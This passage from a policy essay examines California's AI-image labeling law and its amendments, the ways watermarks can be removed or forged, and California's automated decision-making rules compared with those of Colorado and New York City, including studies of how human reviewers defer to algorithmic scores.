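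*California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Becker calling the result "a global standard really because of my bill". That gives California too much credit, since the EU adopted its AI Act four months before Newsom signed SB 942.

The second change, SB 1000, took effect on September 30, 2026, eight weeks after the law started. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the main changes. The law now covers generative AI systems of any size that are open to the public in California, with a temporary exemption until 2029 for assistive technology. Companies must still embed hidden labels, but no longer have to offer visible ones. A "disclosure verification tool" replaces the detection tool. The new tool still reads the hidden information, but a company can now use another firm's tool to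 comply.

Dropping the visible option is probably only a small loss for ordinary users. They can't see a hidden label without a tool, but the person who made the image decided whether to add a visible one, and someone planning to deceive others would never have done so.

### Removing and forging labels

The most serious objection in 2024 was that people could remove the labels. TechNet pointed to University of Maryland researchers who had broken every method then available for watermarking, which hides a pattern in the content itself. Cropping, resizing or taking a screenshot was enough to defeat some watermarks. The researchers had also added fake watermarks to images. The committee described how someone could easily do this by feeding a genuine photo into an AI system and having it return the same photo with an AI label. A politician could do this to discredit a real but embarrassing picture.

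The bill left the labeling method open and did not require watermarks. Labels had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as was technically feasible. The committee suggested that a company could also keep hashes of everything its system made and check uploaded files against them. Ordinary hashes have the same weakness here as in DROP, because changing a single pixel produces a different hash. A looser kind of fingerprint can still match a file after small edits, but it also produces some false matches.

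Research since then supports the critics. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that removes watermarks from images without knowing how they work. It cut the detection rate for the most resilient watermarking method they tested to 43%. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an image is real, though a label is still useful evidence that it came from AI. The law can help most with images that people share without trying to hide where they came from.

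*Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, said the bill had no opposition by the time Newsom signed it. Four business groups had opposed it in June 2024. They may have dropped their objections after amendments exempted AI-generated text and removed the requirement that companies identify which parts of an image AI had changed.

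### Separate detectors and small companies

Another problem is that each tool only has to recognize its own company's content. Someone who receives a suspicious video usually doesn't know which system made it, so they might have to try Google's tool, then OpenAI's, then a dozen others. Kemp's answer was to require each tool to have an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use it automatically. A single app could then send the video to every tool at once. In Becker's announcement, Kemp predicted that the requirement would create "an ecosystem of tools and technology".

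This is a good design, and like DROP, it lets one request reach many companies. It depends on somebody building the app and on every company's API working. SB 1000 makes that easier by requiring labels to follow, or work with, widely recognized industry standards, so one tool could read the labels of many companies.

The original threshold of a million users exempted most small developers, although a small company with a popular free product could still reach it. SB 1000 removed that exemption with good reason, because someone who wants an unlabeled deepfake can choose a small service. But a two-person startup now has the same basic duties as Google. It can use somebody else's verification tool, which should reduce the cost.

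Open-source systems are harder to regulate because anyone who downloads one can delete the code that adds the labels. SB 942 required companies to revoke the license of anyone they knew had done this. Under SB 1000, a company that learns of such a change has 72 hours to end the license or send a warning. A warned licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Companies don't have to look for violations, and scammers are unlikely to follow the terms of a license.

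### Labels in practice

Before the law took effect, a 2025 study of 50 widely used image generators by Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 38% had adequate hidden marking. In mid-August 2026, Gonzalez reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that some of the required detection tools were missing. Six weeks later, SB 1000 changed what those tools had to do, so companies had to revisit their plans.

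Labels that companies add often disappear when people post the content. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with standard origin information to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that several major platforms had labeled only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it audited.

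The platform rules that start in January 2027 address this failure by requiring large platforms to check posts for origin information in standard formats and show users what they find. Platforms also must not knowingly remove that information. If they comply, a video like the Post's should keep its label, though a screen recording of it could still lose the label.

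## California's rules on automated decisions

Proposition 24 required CalPrivacy to write rules that let people find out about automated decisions and opt out of them. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027, to meet the requirements for automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The rules give Californians some of the rights Kemp asked for in his book, but only when software makes a decision more or less on its own.

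### Which decisions count

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business "substantially replaces" people when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must:

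- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A spreadsheet that rejects people by formula is ADMT unless somebody properly reviews the results. The same test applies to any other type of software, including an advanced AI model.

The ADMT requirements apply only to "significant decisions", which provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Employment decisions include hiring, pay, promotion, suspension and firing, for contractors as well as employees, so a gig driver's pay and suspension count. Decisions about assigning work count only for employees. Advertising doesn't count, and insurance is not on the list.

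### Notice, explanation and opting out

A business has to notify people before it uses ADMT to make a significant decision about them. The notice must explain the specific purpose, how the software uses their information, and how the business would decide if they opted out. After the decision, they can ask the business to explain the software's logic and how its output affected the result. The explanation must let them understand how the software processed their data, which may mean giving them their score. The business can leave out trade secrets.

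People can opt out before or after the business starts using the software on them. If they opt out afterward, the business has 15 business days to stop. It can't make them verify their identity first, and a cookie banner isn't an acceptable way to offer the choice.

A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out in three cases. The first is when people can appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output, considers whatever they submit and can overturn the decision. The second is for hiring or admissions software that only assesses how well someone would perform, as long as it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The third is for software that only assigns work or sets pay, on the same conditions.

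A rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to opt out or appeal, though the employer must still give them the notice and explanation. An earlier draft would have required businesses to evaluate such software and add safeguards before using this exception, according to a California Privacy Protection Agency fact sheet. Under the final rules, the software must work and not discriminate, but the exception doesn't require a particular test.

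### Risk assessments

Businesses must also do a risk assessment before they use ADMT for a significant decision. They must do one for some other activities too, including selling personal data, processing sensitive data, and using software to infer things about workers or students from systematic monitoring.

In the assessment, the business has to describe the data it needs, the possible harms, its safeguards and, for ADMT, the software's logic. Someone who takes part in deciding whether the project goes ahead must approve the assessment. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the privacy risks outweigh the benefits, but the business itself decides whether they do.

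Businesses have until December 31, 2027, to complete assessments for activities that began before 2026 and are still going. By April 1, 2028, they must send the agency a summary and an executive's sworn statement that they did the assessments. They must send the assessments themselves only if the agency or the attorney general asks, and then within 30 days.

### A rental application

Suppose a landlord large enough for the CCPA to apply uses its own software to score applicants from their application forms. One applicant scores 48, below the cutoff of 60.

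If the software rejects her automatically, the landlord has used ADMT to make a significant decision. The landlord should have notified her when collecting her information, and must give her an explanation if she asks. The landlord must also let her opt out or appeal to a person. If the landlord offers an appeal, she could send proof of a better-paid job, and the reviewer would have to consider it.

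If a clerk approves every result without reading it, the clerk hasn't reviewed or analyzed anything. There is then no human involvement under the rules, and the landlord owes the applicant the same things. The same is true if the clerk reads every application but has no power to change the result. Staff sometimes lack that power. In 2021 a Massachusetts management company rejected Mary Louis over her tenant-screening score and told her it couldn't override the result.

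Finally, if a manager understands the score, reads the whole application, calls the applicant's previous landlord and has the authority to accept her despite a low score, the software isn't ADMT. The landlord owes her no ADMT notice, explanation, opt-out or appeal, even if the manager rejects her mainly because of that score. She can still use her ordinary CCPA right to ask what information the landlord has about her.

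Many landlords buy scores from screening companies instead. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act generally governs these companies' reports, and the CCPA exempts activities that the federal law regulates, so California's rules may miss much of the tenant scoring. Under the federal law, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a report must tell the applicant, who can get a copy and dispute mistakes.

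### The same applicant in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also applies from January 1, 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The automatic rejection and the clerk's approval would both qualify, as would the manager's decision if the score affected it.

A Colorado landlord must tell applicants that it uses the software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the landlord must explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask which software it was and where her data came from, have factual errors corrected, and request a human review. The reviewer must not "default to the system output", but the landlord has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

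California protects a rental applicant better against a fully automated rejection, because Colorado gives her no right to opt out. When a person makes the decision with the help of a score, Colorado gives her much more protection. Colorado's law also applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. It can cover rejections and also worse terms, such as a deposit so high that she can't take the apartment.

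Proving that a score influenced a manager can be difficult. Colorado's draft rules from October 2026 would presume that it did if the manager saw the score and the decision matched it. The landlord could rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A good manager and a good scoring system will often agree, so the presumption could penalize companies for having accurate software. That is true, but the landlord has records that the applicant doesn't, so it seems reasonable to make the landlord show what its manager did.

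### How the rules became narrower

An earlier draft of California's rules was closer to Colorado's. In November 2024 the board voted 4–1 to start formal rulemaking on a draft covering technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions. This included any output that a person used as a key factor. Under that draft, if the manager in the example had relied mainly on the score, the landlord would have owed the applicant a notice and an explanation.

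The proposal also covered decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries. It would have let people opt out of some kinds of profiling, including behavioral advertising based on what they did on a company's own site. By May 2025, the draft covered only technology that "substantially replaced" human decisions and no longer covered this kind of advertising, according to the law firm Metaverse Law.

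The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would escape the rules by calling their software AI. The agency replied that the definition of automated decision-making technology makes clear that the rules still apply when the technology uses AI. The deletion affected risk assessments more. The November draft would have required them for training a wide range of AI models, including ones that could generate deepfakes. The final rules cover training for significant decisions and for technologies such as facial and emotion recognition.

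The expected costs fell too. In 2024 the agency's economic analysis put the first-year cost of the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, at about $3.5 billion. CalMatters reported in May 2025 that the changes would cut the first-year cost of the ADMT rules from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. Most of the saving probably came from covering fewer companies, so the figures don't show that the same protections became cheaper.

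Kemp started work three days before the board discussed narrowing the draft in April 2025. His staff prepared the revisions, which left the rules further from the proposals in his book. But the board chose the final text, and it adopted the rules 5–0 on July 24, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

### Did the drafts go too far?

CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency had exceeded its authority and was making decisions that belonged to the legislature and the governor. Governor Newsom made a similar argument in a letter that April, warning of substantial costs and urging the agency to stay within its mandate under Proposition 24. The board was already considering a narrower draft by then, so it's hard to say how much difference his letter made.

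Mactaggart's objections carried particular weight because he had written Proposition 24. He cast the only vote against the November draft, arguing that it went well beyond privacy and would regulate ordinary business software. By July 2025 he was ready to approve the narrower version. "We can always come back and reevaluate it," he said, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*.

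The critics' strongest argument was about advertising. Proposition 24's opt-out for targeted ads doesn't cover ads that a company bases on what people do on its own site, so an agency that adds them is arguably changing what voters approved. There is also a democratic case for leaving broad AI policy to elected legislators, especially when the rules would cost billions of dollars.

The argument is weaker for jobs and housing. Proposition 24 directed the agency to write access and opt-out rules for ADMT, and it didn't limit them to decisions that software makes alone. The agency could have dropped advertising from the rules and still covered scores that people rely on heavily. That would have cost more than the final version, but it would have protected the people these systems affect most.

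### Does a human reviewer solve the problem?

Unions and privacy groups objected that companies could escape the narrower rules by adding a nominal reviewer. This would be illegal, because a clerk who approves everything unread doesn't meet California's test. But each company decides whether its own reviewers meet the test, and it saves money by deciding that they do. Rejected applicants then receive no notice, so they have no reason to suspect anything is wrong.

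Nominal review can happen on a large scale. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the system.

Even reviewers who look at the evidence often follow bad advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

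Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in hiring. In their 2025 study, 528 people chose among job candidates, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without them, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the system was severely biased, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The participants weren't making real hiring decisions, so they may have been less careful than a manager would be.

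Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found more encouraging results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. They studied a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. Workers were more likely to depart from the wrong scores than from the correct ones, although they didn't know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to do so. The workers had other information about each family and experience judging such calls.

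Human review can catch errors, but whether it does depends on who the reviewers are and what else they know. California's rules require reviewers to analyze other relevant information and have real authority, which should help. But the rules don't require that reviewers have enough time for each case, or any evidence that they ever disagree with the software. A leasing agent with 80 applications to finish by Friday may meet these requirements and still accept nearly every score.

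### New York City's experience

New York City's hiring-algorithm law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use covered tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor, and companies decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test.

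*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to publish anything.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

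CalPrivacy has an advantage over New York because its auditors don't have to wait for complaints. They could compare reviewers' decisions with the software's recommendations and ask how long the reviewers spent on each case. But a company that says its software isn't ADMT doesn't have to do the risk assessment that using ADMT would require, so the agency may have no assessment to request. Requiring companies to record how often their reviewers overrule the software would make nominal review much easier to detect.
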